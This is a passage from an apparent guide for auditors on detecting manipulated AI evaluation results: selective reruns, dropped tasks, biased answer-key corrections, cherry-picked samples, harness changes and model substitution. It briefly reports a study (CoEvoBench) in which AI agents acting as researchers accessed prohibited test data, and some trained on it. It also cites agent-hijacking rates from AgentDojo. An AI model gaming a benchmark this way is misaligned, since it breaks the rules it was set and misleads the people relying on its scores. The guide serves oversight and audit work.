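Rerunning pass 2 was legitimate because the computer stopped it for a reason unrelated to the score. Pass 3 should count because nobody identified a fault in it. Pass 1 needs investigation because a badly configured tool would normally make the model do worse, and the developer should explain how this one could have produced the highest score. If the explanation is unconvincing, the three complete passes together give 138 successes out of 360, or 38.3%, which is much closer to the threshold than the published figure.

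Deciding to rerun trials after seeing the scores can be legitimate, because staff often notice a harness bug only when a score looks strange. When they fix the bug, they should rerun every trial it could have affected, including those with convenient results, and keep the original results. The auditor should also ask whether staff looked as hard for bugs that made the model score too low as for bugs that made it score too high.

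A second test compares the results of discarded trials with those of their replacements. In the original example of 600 trials, the developer might have replaced 24 earlier trials because of "harness errors". If the model succeeded in 18 of the discarded trials but only seven of the replacements, difficulty can't explain the difference, because both groups cover the same tasks. If the errors were unrelated to the outcomes, a drop this large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

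Restoring the 24 original trials would raise the score only from 31.0% to 32.8%. The pattern is still worth investigating, because whoever replaced these trials may have chosen them for their results and done the same in other evaluations. The auditor also has to rule out the innocent explanation that a real bug gave the model credit for tasks it hadn't solved. Reading the transcripts of the 18 successes should settle that. If the discarded trials crashed before producing any outcome, the auditor can't make this comparison and has to rely on the error logs.

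The developer may justify its exclusions by a rule, such as "discard trials in which the server took more than 60 seconds to respond". The auditor should check that the earliest dated version of the rule is older than the first score, then apply the rule to all the trials. If 40 trials had slow servers and the developer discarded only the 24 with the most successes, the rule was reasonable but the developer did not follow it.

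### Runs that agree too closely

A developer that reports several runs can make them look more consistent by leaving out the unusual ones. Suppose the 600 trials consist of five passes with 37, 37, 37, 38 and 37 successes. If every task had the same 31% chance of success, the number of successes would typically vary by about five from pass to pass, and five independent passes would agree this closely only about one time in 5,000.

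The same five numbers are unremarkable if the model solved the same 37 tasks in every pass and one more task in a single pass. The auditor therefore has to compare the spread with the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the individual tasks, not with a standard error calculated from the overall score. If the passes agree too closely even by that measure, the developer may have dropped some runs or copied results, or the harness may have returned stored answers instead of running the model again.

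Examining the spread of results across runs is a weak test when there are only two or three runs, and a normal spread doesn't rule out picking. If a developer publishes only one run, the auditor has no spread to examine.

### Registering the plan in advance

All these checks are easier if the developer writes down its plan before testing and gives a dated copy to someone outside the company. Scientists call this preregistration. Publication venues for AI research did not require it, but *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it, while acknowledging that it can add stress and lengthen projects.

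*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering it helps prevent a developer from changing the threshold after seeing the results, but doesn't by itself determine which runs count.

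For the invented evaluation, the plan should name the checkpoint, the prompt and the threshold. It should also specify the number of attempts, how to treat crashes, the maximum number of reruns, and how to combine scores from multiple runs. A plan that contains only "we will run the cyber evaluation before release" would still allow all four kinds of picking. Reuel and colleagues leave such commitments out of their published evaluation cards and refer readers to separate registration systems, so an auditor who sees only the card will have to ask for the plan.

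Plans often have to change, so an auditor shouldn't treat every change as suspicious. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a registered study with 147 logged amendments, each with a record of how the researchers had verified it. They stopped and restarted four defective launches, and they kept every negative result. A log like this lets an auditor compare the date of each change with the dates of the scores.

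A developer could still run the evaluation privately, see the result, and then register a plan that fits it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering before the models are available. The researchers tested 14 existing models, then fixed their full method on 25 March 2026 and committed to applying it to eligible models released after that date. The first of these, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and five later models were follow-ups.

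A developer has access to its own models long before release, so a release date would not give an auditor the same protection. The developer would have to register its plan before the checkpoint exists. If it registers the plan on 1 March and the training system saves the checkpoint on 3 March, nobody can have tested that checkpoint before the plan was registered. The developer may have tested a very similar one on 28 February, so the auditor should also ask for the results from the checkpoints just before the 3 March one.

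## Checking the test questions and answer keys

A developer can register its plan, run the evaluation once and report every trial, and still publish a misleading score if someone has altered the test set. Staff may have dropped tasks, kept a chosen subset, corrected answer keys after reading the model's output, or mixed tasks from two versions of the test. Recalculating the score won't reveal these changes, because it uses the same altered test set.

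### Comparing the removed tasks with the rest

Suppose, in a variation of the example, that the model attempts each of the 120 tasks once and solves 48, which is exactly the 40% danger threshold. Staff then remove 20 tasks as unsuitable, including 18 that the model had solved. That leaves 30 successes in 100 tasks, so the developer reports 30%.

The auditor can expose this by comparing the model's results on the removed and kept tasks. The model solved 18 of the 20 removed tasks (90%) but only 30% of the kept ones. If staff had picked the 20 tasks without regard to the results, the model would have solved about eight of them on average, and the chance of 18 or more is below one in a million.

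The same comparison shows how much a removal can matter. If staff remove *m* of *N* tasks,

reported score − full score = *m* / (*N* − *m*) × (full score − score on the removed tasks)

In the example, this is 20/100 × (40% − 90%), or −10 percentage points. Removing only two tasks could have lowered the score by about one point at most.

A lopsided result doesn't prove that anyone chose which tasks to remove based on their outcomes, because some good reasons for removing a task are related to whether the model solved it. The auditor has to compare the results with the stated reason for removal.

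| Stated reason | Expected results on the removed tasks | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The practice server would not start | Few or no successes | How the model solved 18 of them |
| The task had a loophole | Many successes | Whether the 18 transcripts show the model using it, and whether any kept task has the same loophole |
| The answer had leaked online | Many successes, with little work | When the leak happened, and when staff noticed it |
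| The task duplicated another one | About the same success rate as its twin | The results for each pair |

As with discarded trials, the auditor should apply the stated reason to all 120 tasks, including those the developer kept.

If staff removed the tasks before the model attempted them, the auditor has no results to compare and knows only that the full score would have been between 30 and 50 successes out of 120, or 25.0% to 41.7%. The model would have had to solve at least 18 of the 20 missing tasks to reach the threshold. The developer can determine the full score by running the model on those tasks.

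### Comparing the test set with an original

The auditor can make this comparison only if it knows that tasks are missing. For a public test set, the auditor can check this by downloading the original release and comparing it with the developer's copy.

| Comparison | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Removed tasks | Swaps that leave the total unchanged |
| Task identifiers | Removed, added or swapped tasks | New wording or a new answer under an old identifier |
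| Hash of each task with its answer key | Any change to either | Whether the change matters |

Hashing the whole file is quicker than hashing each task separately, and a match shows that the two files are identical. But the hash also changes if someone saves the same tasks in a different order, so a mismatch doesn't show whether any task was changed. Hashing each task separately identifies the ones that differ, which the auditor can then read.

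Different versions of a test can have the same name but different questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) notes that its scores on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions) differ slightly from those in an earlier post because OpenAI obtained the earlier scores on a former version of the test. If a developer compares a new model with an old one using scores from different versions, part of the difference may come from the questions.

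The copy the developer sends may also differ from the one it used. The auditor can compare the original tasks with the transcripts, which contain the wording of each task as the model received it. Transcripts don't normally contain the answer keys, because the harness hides those from the model. To check the keys, the auditor needs a hash that the harness saved during the run. Without one, the auditor can regrade the stored output with the original keys.

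An auditor can't check a private test set against a public release. If an outside contractor wrote the tasks, the auditor should get a dated copy directly from the contractor. If the developer wrote them, it can give the auditor a copy before the first run, or a hash of each task if the contents are too sensitive to share. Anyone can work out a short answer from its hash by trying every possibility, so the developer should add a random string to each answer before hashing it and reveal the strings later.

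The auditor should then read the change history from the deposit date onwards. Version-control software such as Git records who changed each line, when, and usually why. The dates come from the computer of the person making the change, and staff can rewrite the history, so the auditor should compare the history with the server's log of when each change arrived. For every change staff made after seeing a score, the developer should report the score on both the old and the new test set.

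### The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out

OpenAI, for example, disclosed an exclusion in its reporting on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix, and software tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the test as a subset of an older benchmark, made up of tasks that people had checked for faults. The SWE-bench website gives the subset's size as 500 tasks.

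In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Beside the chart, OpenAI wrote that the solutions to the other 23 "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", but in a footnote it wrote that those tasks "could not run" on it. A task that sometimes passes is different from one that can't run at all, so an auditor would ask for the error logs to see which had happened.

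If the 23 excluded tasks all counted as failures, the score would fall from 74.9% to 71.5%, the lowest it could be on all 500 tasks. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357.3 successes, and 357.3 / 500 is 71.5%. Because 357.3 is not a whole number, OpenAI probably averaged several attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* includes the same calculation for an earlier model, but OpenAI did not repeat it for GPT-5.

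| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 54.6% | 74.9% |
| Counted as failures | 52.1% | 71.5% |
| Counted as successes | 56.7% | 76.1% |

OpenAI called it conservative to count the 23 missing tasks as failures. That is right for an ability that a company advertises, but in a test for dangerous abilities, the cautious assumption is that the model would have solved all of them.

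In November 2025 OpenAI switched to the full set of 500 tasks, and *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 72.8% on it. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved about 29% of the 23 restored tasks, far below its rate on the rest. But the set-up may well have changed too. In August OpenAI had given GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and the November post doesn't mention such a prompt.

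This was a fairly good disclosure. OpenAI gave the number of missing tasks, a reason and all 23 identifiers, so anyone could run the missing tasks. The list was identical to the one it had published with GPT-4.1 four months earlier, so OpenAI can't have chosen the tasks to suit GPT-5's results. If "solutions" means the reference solutions that come with the benchmark, the reason also has nothing to do with any model. An auditor can check this kind of reason by running each reference solution several times on the developer's machines, since a task doesn't work there if its known correct fix fails.

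Other organisations have left out different tasks. The research group Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. The other 16 do not run reliably on its systems, typically because they need network access or have incompatible software versions. Epoch AI also changed the list of tests for one task it kept, which comparing task identifiers would not detect. At least one model on another leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so those tasks can work elsewhere.

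Epoch AI estimates that its exclusions would change one model's score on that leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, though the largest possible effect is 3.2 points. It also reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. The name "SWE-bench Verified" has therefore referred to at least four different sets of tasks. A model that scored 73% on all 500 would appear to be behind GPT-5, which scored 74.9%, even though GPT-5 might have scored only 71.5% on all 500. A fair comparison uses only the tasks that both models attempted.

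### Correcting answers after seeing the output

Answer keys contain mistakes, and people often notice them by reading what a model did. Correcting them is legitimate, but choosing which answers to check can bias the score even if every correction is right.

The model in the earlier example solved 48 of 120 tasks, or 40%. Four of those successes might be undeserved because the grader accepted incomplete answers, and five of the 72 failures might really be correct. Staff who found 40% surprisingly high might check only the successes, remove those four, and report 44 out of 120, or 36.7%. If they also checked the failures, the corrected score would be 49 out of 120, or 40.8%, which is above the threshold.

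OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Many tests required details, such as a particular function name, or features that the task description didn't mention.

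OpenAI looked for faults only in tasks that a model had often failed. The audit therefore can't show how many of the other 362 tasks accept wrong solutions, and correcting only the faults OpenAI found would have raised scores. OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later reviewed that benchmark too, looking for faults in both directions. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They formed a judgment from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis or a model's transcript, which makes the model's answer less likely to influence their idea of a correct one.

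The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The engineers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. However, the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so their review provides little evidence about the other 445.

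An auditor should ask who corrected each answer key, whether that person had seen the model's answer, and how staff chose which tasks to check. If staff checked only one kind of result, the auditor can review a random sample of the other kind.

A model's success on a task is weak evidence that the task is sound. By September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was 97.0%. If that run used all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. The reviewers may have been too strict, but models may also remember the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning for one of them included an option that the task description didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it.

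### Subsets chosen to look representative

So far the auditor has known what the full test set contains. Selection is harder to detect if the developer supplies only some of the tasks and calls them representative. The auditor can check that these tasks have the same mix of topics and difficulty as the full set, but a subset can match on both and still contain too many tasks that the model failed.

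Researchers have studied this problem in audits of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers a company that publishes part of its data as evidence of fairness. In a simulated example, a lender approved one group of applicants 20 percentage points more often than another. From 1,000 applicants, an algorithm selected 200 among whom the gap was less than 10 points.

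The researchers then compared the incomes in this subset with those of 200 other applicants using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution. At the most favourable setting, the test flagged about 5% of the subsets chosen this way, which is how often it would flag an honestly chosen one. A cruder way of choosing the applicants was easier to detect.

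Fukuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with real data. One dataset came from COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, and another from census records on income. The standard tests were too weak for data with this many variables, so the researchers measured the overall distance between the published subset and a separate reference sample. For COMPAS, the chosen subsets could be as close to the reference sample as random subsets were.

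The detector in the lending example did not have the lender's decisions for its 200 reference applicants. With those decisions, it could have measured the approval gap directly. The standard error would have been about 7 points, so it would usually have detected a 20-point gap even in such a small sample.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the detector much more information. An auditor sees only the company's sample, but a supervisory authority can compare that sample with the full data, including the decisions. The paper measures fairness by dividing the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions by the higher. A common legal minimum for this ratio is 0.8, and all seven of the paper's datasets fell below it.

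They tried several ways of producing a misleading sample and applied seven statistical tests, each at the 95% confidence level. The table shows the highest ratio in any sample that passed all seven tests, for samples of 10% and 20% of the data.

| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
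| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

On three datasets, an unfair system could appear to meet the legal minimum ratio of 0.8 without any test flagging the submitted sample. On the other four, the tests kept the apparent ratio well below 0.8. These results are pessimistic for the auditor because the researchers assumed the company knew which tests it would face and could try many samples before submitting one.

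The tests were good at detecting altered records. On three datasets, one type of test rejected every sample from the methods that changed people's details. The samples that best escaped detection reused genuine records in different proportions, so an auditor who checks each record in such a sample will find nothing wrong.

The bank fraud data started far below the legal minimum, but a sample could make it look perfect. Lafargue and colleagues explain that only about 1% of its records were positive cases, so a few changes were enough. Tests for dangerous abilities can have the same weakness, because successes may be very rare. If a model succeeds in 10 of 1,000 trials, even an honest random sample of 100 will contain no successes about 35% of the time, so a sample with none would look normal.

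### Who chooses the sample

Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and a combination of tests, both of which leave less room for manipulation. But an authority with enough access to run these tests already has the full data and could calculate the fairness ratio from them. The tests are useful for deciding whether a company submitted a misleading sample, but calculating the ratio is a more direct way to find out whether its system is fair.

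The auditor of an AI evaluation should either hold the whole test set and its results or choose the sample itself. If the tasks are too sensitive to hand over, the developer can supply the identifier, verdict and a hash for every task. The auditor then recalculates the score from the complete list and picks which tasks to read, as it would with sensitive transcripts. "Typical" tasks selected by the developer can help the auditor understand the test, but the auditor can't use them to estimate a percentage for the whole test set.

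An auditor that can't get the full set can still make undisclosed changes risky by holding a few records of its own. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calls these records "canaries" and calculates the chance of detecting manipulation with 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them. Detection was most likely for the dataset that was most unfair to begin with.

The same idea works for the 120 tasks. Suppose an outside author keeps copies of some randomly chosen tasks, and the developer doesn't know which ones. If staff secretly replace 20 of the 120, the chance that the copies reveal at least one replacement is 60% with five copies, 85% with ten and 98% with 20. If staff replace only two tasks, the chance with 20 copies is only about 31%.

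## Checking the code, settings and model version behind the scores

The same model can score quite differently on the same 120 tasks depending on the harness, which sets the model's instructions, tools and limits. An auditor checking the 31.0% score therefore has to examine the code and settings that produced the 600 trials, and needs evidence that the model tested was the one the developer described.

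### Reading the code and the settings

The auditor starts by identifying the exact version of the harness the developer used. Version-control software gives each saved state of the code an identifier, and some evaluation software, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs, stores it with the results. Inspect's viewer displays the identifier beside the dataset, grader and token count, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*. The identifier doesn't cover edits that were never saved to the version history, so the auditor should also ask for a copy of the code from the machine that ran the evaluation.

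The next step is to compare this code with the published version or, if there isn't one, with the version the developer used for its previous model. Most differences will be harmless, but small ones can change a score. Release notes from UK AISI list a fix for blank answer choices, which had shifted the letters of the other answers. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on Inspect. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows a new version number for the benchmark after each Inspect upgrade, so it is easy to see which code produced each score.

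Some settings affect scores much more than others. Epoch AI found that the choice of harness had the largest effect of any part of the set-up, while prompt wording and temperature (how randomly the model picks words) made little difference on a simple test. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found that changing the computing resources available for each task moved scores by several points.

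| Setting | Effect on a score | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, including tools | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Code; tool calls in the transcripts |
| Interface for sending requests to the model | 23 points on tau-bench, according to the developer MiniMax | Request logs |
| Computing resources for each task | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Settings of the practice servers |
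| Prompt and temperature | 74% to 80% for gpt-oss on 198 questions, which could be chance | Settings file; first message of each transcript |
| Time, step and token limits | Unfinished attempts count as failures | Reason each trial ended |
| Attempts allowed | 31.0% could become 100% if one success in five counted as solving a task | Scoring script |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals count as failures | Server settings; refusals in the transcripts |

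A settings file records the settings someone requested, which may differ from those the model ran with. Epoch AI found that one cloud provider never received the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The auditor can catch this by comparing the settings with the transcripts. If the "high effort" trials used no more tokens than the "low effort" ones, the setting probably had no effect.

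If the discrepancy is in a limit, the auditor can estimate its largest possible effect without running new trials. Suppose the developer described a limit of 100 steps but the code stopped the model after 50. If 30 of the 414 failed trials ended at step 50, the worst case is that the model would have succeeded in all of them, for a score of 216 out of 600, or 36.0%. If 70 did, the worst case is 42.7%, which is above the danger threshold, and the auditor needs new trials to find out whether the model would actually cross it. The estimate can be too low if the model had been told its limit and stopped early. In FrontierMath, for instance, models were told that they could use a million tokens but would have to answer once they reached 660,000, so the limit could end an attempt that never reached a million tokens. A wrong prompt or a missing tool affects every trial, so the auditor can't estimate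 its effect this way.

The software around the tasks can also change after release. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed their ranking. The stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard but doesn't help a developer whose claim depends on staying below 40%, because such fixes could raise the score past that threshold.

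Developers' published scores are often right, at least on simple tests. When Epoch AI ran the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond itself, most developers' scores closely matched its results. Scores on hacking evaluations may be less reliable because there are far more settings to get wrong.

### Running the grader again

The auditor can now run the grader on the stored transcripts and check whether the verdicts are the same. If the grader is ordinary code, all 600 verdicts should match.

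Suppose the regrade produces 193 successes instead of 186. The auditor should run both the current grader and the version from the day of the evaluation. If only the current grader gives 193, someone has changed it since the evaluation. If the old version also gives 193, someone may have edited the verdicts, the answer key or the transcripts, and the auditor can start by checking the seven trials that differ.

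Inspect has a command for regrading, but UK AISI's *inspect score* warns that it runs code named in the log and should be used only on trusted logs. An auditor can't assume a log is trustworthy, and so should run the command on an isolated machine. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the command saves the new verdicts in a separate file by default. The auditor should keep this default to preserve the original.

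Another Inspect command removes trials from a finished result. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, it recalculates the score and rewrites the log in place, but keeps the earlier verdict and records who excluded the trial and why. An auditor who looks only at the current score would miss these exclusions, so it is worth searching every trial's history.

Regrading can't fix a trial in which the model received the wrong question. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest FrontierMath problems. The first problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations got credit for the problem. The second had an error in its problem statement, so Epoch AI had to rerun models. It reran only models that had scored above 10%, which gave weaker models no chance to gain the point.

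A matching regrade also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because the same code will repeat the same mistakes. Some graders don't use the transcript and instead check, for example, whether the model left a certain file on the practice server. To regrade such a trial, the auditor needs a saved copy of the server as it was when the trial ended.

### When the grader is a model

The auditor should have the same grading model regrade all 600 transcripts with the same instructions and settings. The auditor should not expect the new verdicts to match the originals exactly, because an AI grader may give different verdicts on the same transcript.

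The direction of the changes is more useful than their number, because the auditor can interpret it without knowing beforehand how erratic the grader is. If verdicts change only because of the grader's randomness, a transcript is as likely to move from failure to success as the other way. With 24 changed verdicts, the auditor would expect about 12 in each direction. Chance would produce 18 or more moves towards success only about 1% of the time, so a split like that suggests that the grader, its instructions or the stored verdicts have changed.

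A grading model can be consistent and still be wrong, so people should grade a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's grades, starting with the 22 failed trials from the earlier sampling plan.

The developer may no longer have access to the grading model, particularly if another company provided it. The auditor can then regrade the transcripts with a different model and read those on which the two models disagree. This gives a second opinion on the recorded verdicts, but the auditor needs the original model's replies to check that it produced them.

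### An attempt to replay 124 evaluations

In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tested whether public records were good enough to reconstruct earlier results. In August they reported on Inspect Evals, a community collection of evaluations for Inspect. They found 129 candidates in a fixed version of the collection. They excluded one because they had already audited it, and four because a required file or software image could change without notice.

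For each of the remaining 124, they looked for a published claim, such as one model scoring higher than another, and for the records needed to work it out again. They succeeded with 14. The other 110 stopped for these reasons:

| First obstacle | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Nothing tied the code or results to a particular version | 47 |
| No stored outputs from different models on the same tasks | 35 |
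| No complete record of an AI grader's decisions | 9 |
| Other problems, such as no rule for missing results | 12 |
| Various problems in a separate random sample of ten | 7 |

Most of these evaluations may run well, but Qin and Tong did not accept new outputs from a fresh run as a replay of the old result. They also searched only public material, so the missing records may exist privately, and an auditor inside a developer could ask for them. Because the study counted only the first obstacle, finding one missing record might reveal that another is missing.

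Even complete records can support more than one score. AgentDojo measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. Under the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented way of choosing which attacks to count, the same stored outcomes gave 32.0% and 19.7%, which reversed the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 was the hardest to hijack under both methods. The auditor therefore needs both the outputs and the scoring rule in force at the time of the claim.

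### What the finished code leaves out

A review of the final harness can miss how it was developed. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models act as researchers. In each run, one of them had 24 hours to improve a small model and its harness. Each did three runs in each of five areas, for 75 runs in all. The rules barred them from looking up the protected test tasks or their solutions.

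After each run, an AI agent searched the full development record, including commands, file access, downloads and the sources of training data. People then reviewed everything it flagged and confirmed violations in 22 of the 75 runs. All 22 had accessed prohibited data, and six had also trained on it. A search of the finished harnesses found no test content or code written for particular tasks in any run, so a reviewer with only the final code would have cleared all 22.

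The true number may be higher, since people checked only what the agent flagged. But prohibited access was defined broadly and included reading files outside the permitted workspace. Sixteen of the runs had such access but no confirmed training on the data, so the access may not have affected their results.

The study was about AI researchers trying to raise a score, but an auditor of a test for dangerous capabilities has a similar problem. A one-hour time limit looks ordinary in the code, but the change history might show that an engineer cut it from three hours after seeing the model succeed in the second hour. The auditor should therefore read the code alongside the run records and change history, especially if AI agents wrote the harness and left a full log of their work.

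### Whether the tested model is the one described

Comparing hashes of the tested and released weights works only if the hash of the tested weights belongs to the file the evaluation used, so that hash should come from the server's start-up log. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the models are different.

The auditor also needs the serving configuration, meaning the options the server used to run the model. These include the numerical precision of the weights, the standing instructions, the maximum answer length and any safety filters. Storing weights at lower precision saves memory but can change the answers. An online model's name is weaker evidence, because the name can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this can happen even when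 the provider believes it is still serving the same model.

If there is no usable hash, the auditor can compare outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a statistical question: could two collections of answers to the same prompts have come from the same model? One version of the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Call this count *k*, let *x* and *x*′ be answers from the tested model, and let *y* and *y*′ be answers from the released one. The distance between the models is

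MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If two answers from the same model agree at 12 positions on average, and answers from different models agree at nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For identical models it would be about zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate the distance for each split.

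*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the online versions of Llama models deviated from the original weights. But in later tests, described in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025), Gao's method detected less than 20% of the time that a provider had replaced a smaller model with a lower-precision copy. It could also raise false alarms, because different serving software made the same model's answers look different.

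*API-TAIL* (October 2026) is designed to allow for such differences. It first adjusts for how random the answers are overall, then counts those that are still very unlikely for the expected model and compares that count with the counts from a range of legitimate set-ups. All 26 honest services in its main test passed, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that sent 10% of them to another model.

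*One Token Is Enough* describes a cheaper kind of fingerprint. When asked for a random number, each language model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models, so many one-token answers can identify a model. A developer could ask a few hundred such questions at the start of every run and store the answers. An auditor could later use them to check which model was run, though they might not distinguish two checkpoints from the same training run.

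For the 31.0% figure, the auditor already has five opening replies to each of the 120 tasks. The developer can generate corresponding replies from the released model, using the same prompts and settings. The hacking tasks are better for this comparison than general questions because extra training might have changed how the model responds to hacking and little else. A detectable difference between the two sets doesn't mean the score would change, but the developer would need to explain it.

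### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta released. The site later added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

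LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that LMArena changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

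Meta's own label and reply confirm the substitution, and Meta had partly disclosed it. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the benchmark site didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta didn't explain that the result didn't apply to the model people could download.

It is less clear why the released version ranked so much lower. The chat tuning is a likely cause, because voters may prefer friendlier and longer answers, but the published contests don't separate its effect from those of other differences between the versions. Meta's intentions are even harder to establish. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for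 different benchmarks. His testimony is significant, but an auditor would still want the list of which checkpoint produced each published score.

Such a list would have exposed the problem without any statistics. The auditor would only have had to compare "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" with the released model's name and ask what "Experimental" meant.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath problems, when other models were solving less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI found that it solved about 10%.

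BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the 25% December score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did much more computing on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which was consistent with Epoch AI's result. The 25% figure was therefore not necessarily false, but people who remembered only that number expected too much of the product.

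The model had also changed, as OpenAI confirmed to the nonprofit ARC Prize, which had tested both versions on its visual puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December preview scored 76% and 88% at two levels of computing power, while the released o3 scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had less computing power available. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it for cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

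Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and could only suggest reasons for the gap on FrontierMath. Some now have better support than others:

| Possible cause | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per problem | Chen's statement in December; OpenAI's statement to ARC Prize | How many points it added |
| A different model | OpenAI's confirmation to ARC Prize | How the two would compare with equal computing |
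| A different set of problems | Epoch AI used 290 problems and thinks OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 | Which problems OpenAI used |
| A more powerful harness | Epoch AI's suggestion only | Whether OpenAI used one |

If the later set of 290 problems included all 180 earlier ones, something besides the choice of problems must also have changed. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Those answers alone would give o3 a score of 15.5% on the later set, even if it failed every new problem, but Epoch AI's result was about 10%.

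OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to some of the problems, which also raised the suspicion that it had trained on them. Fortune (2025) described the arrangement as part of a benchmarking scandal. Access would have made such training possible, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did it.

If FrontierMath had tested dangerous abilities, the December score would have mattered more, because it showed what the technology could do with enough computing power. A developer that published only the 10% score would have described its product accurately but understated the danger.

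A new run is unlikely to separate the causes now, because Epoch AI has since revised the test. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's original records would be more useful. The preview's answers to each problem would show how it did on the problems that both tests shared, and the token counts would show how much more computing it used.

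## Rerunning a sample of the evaluation

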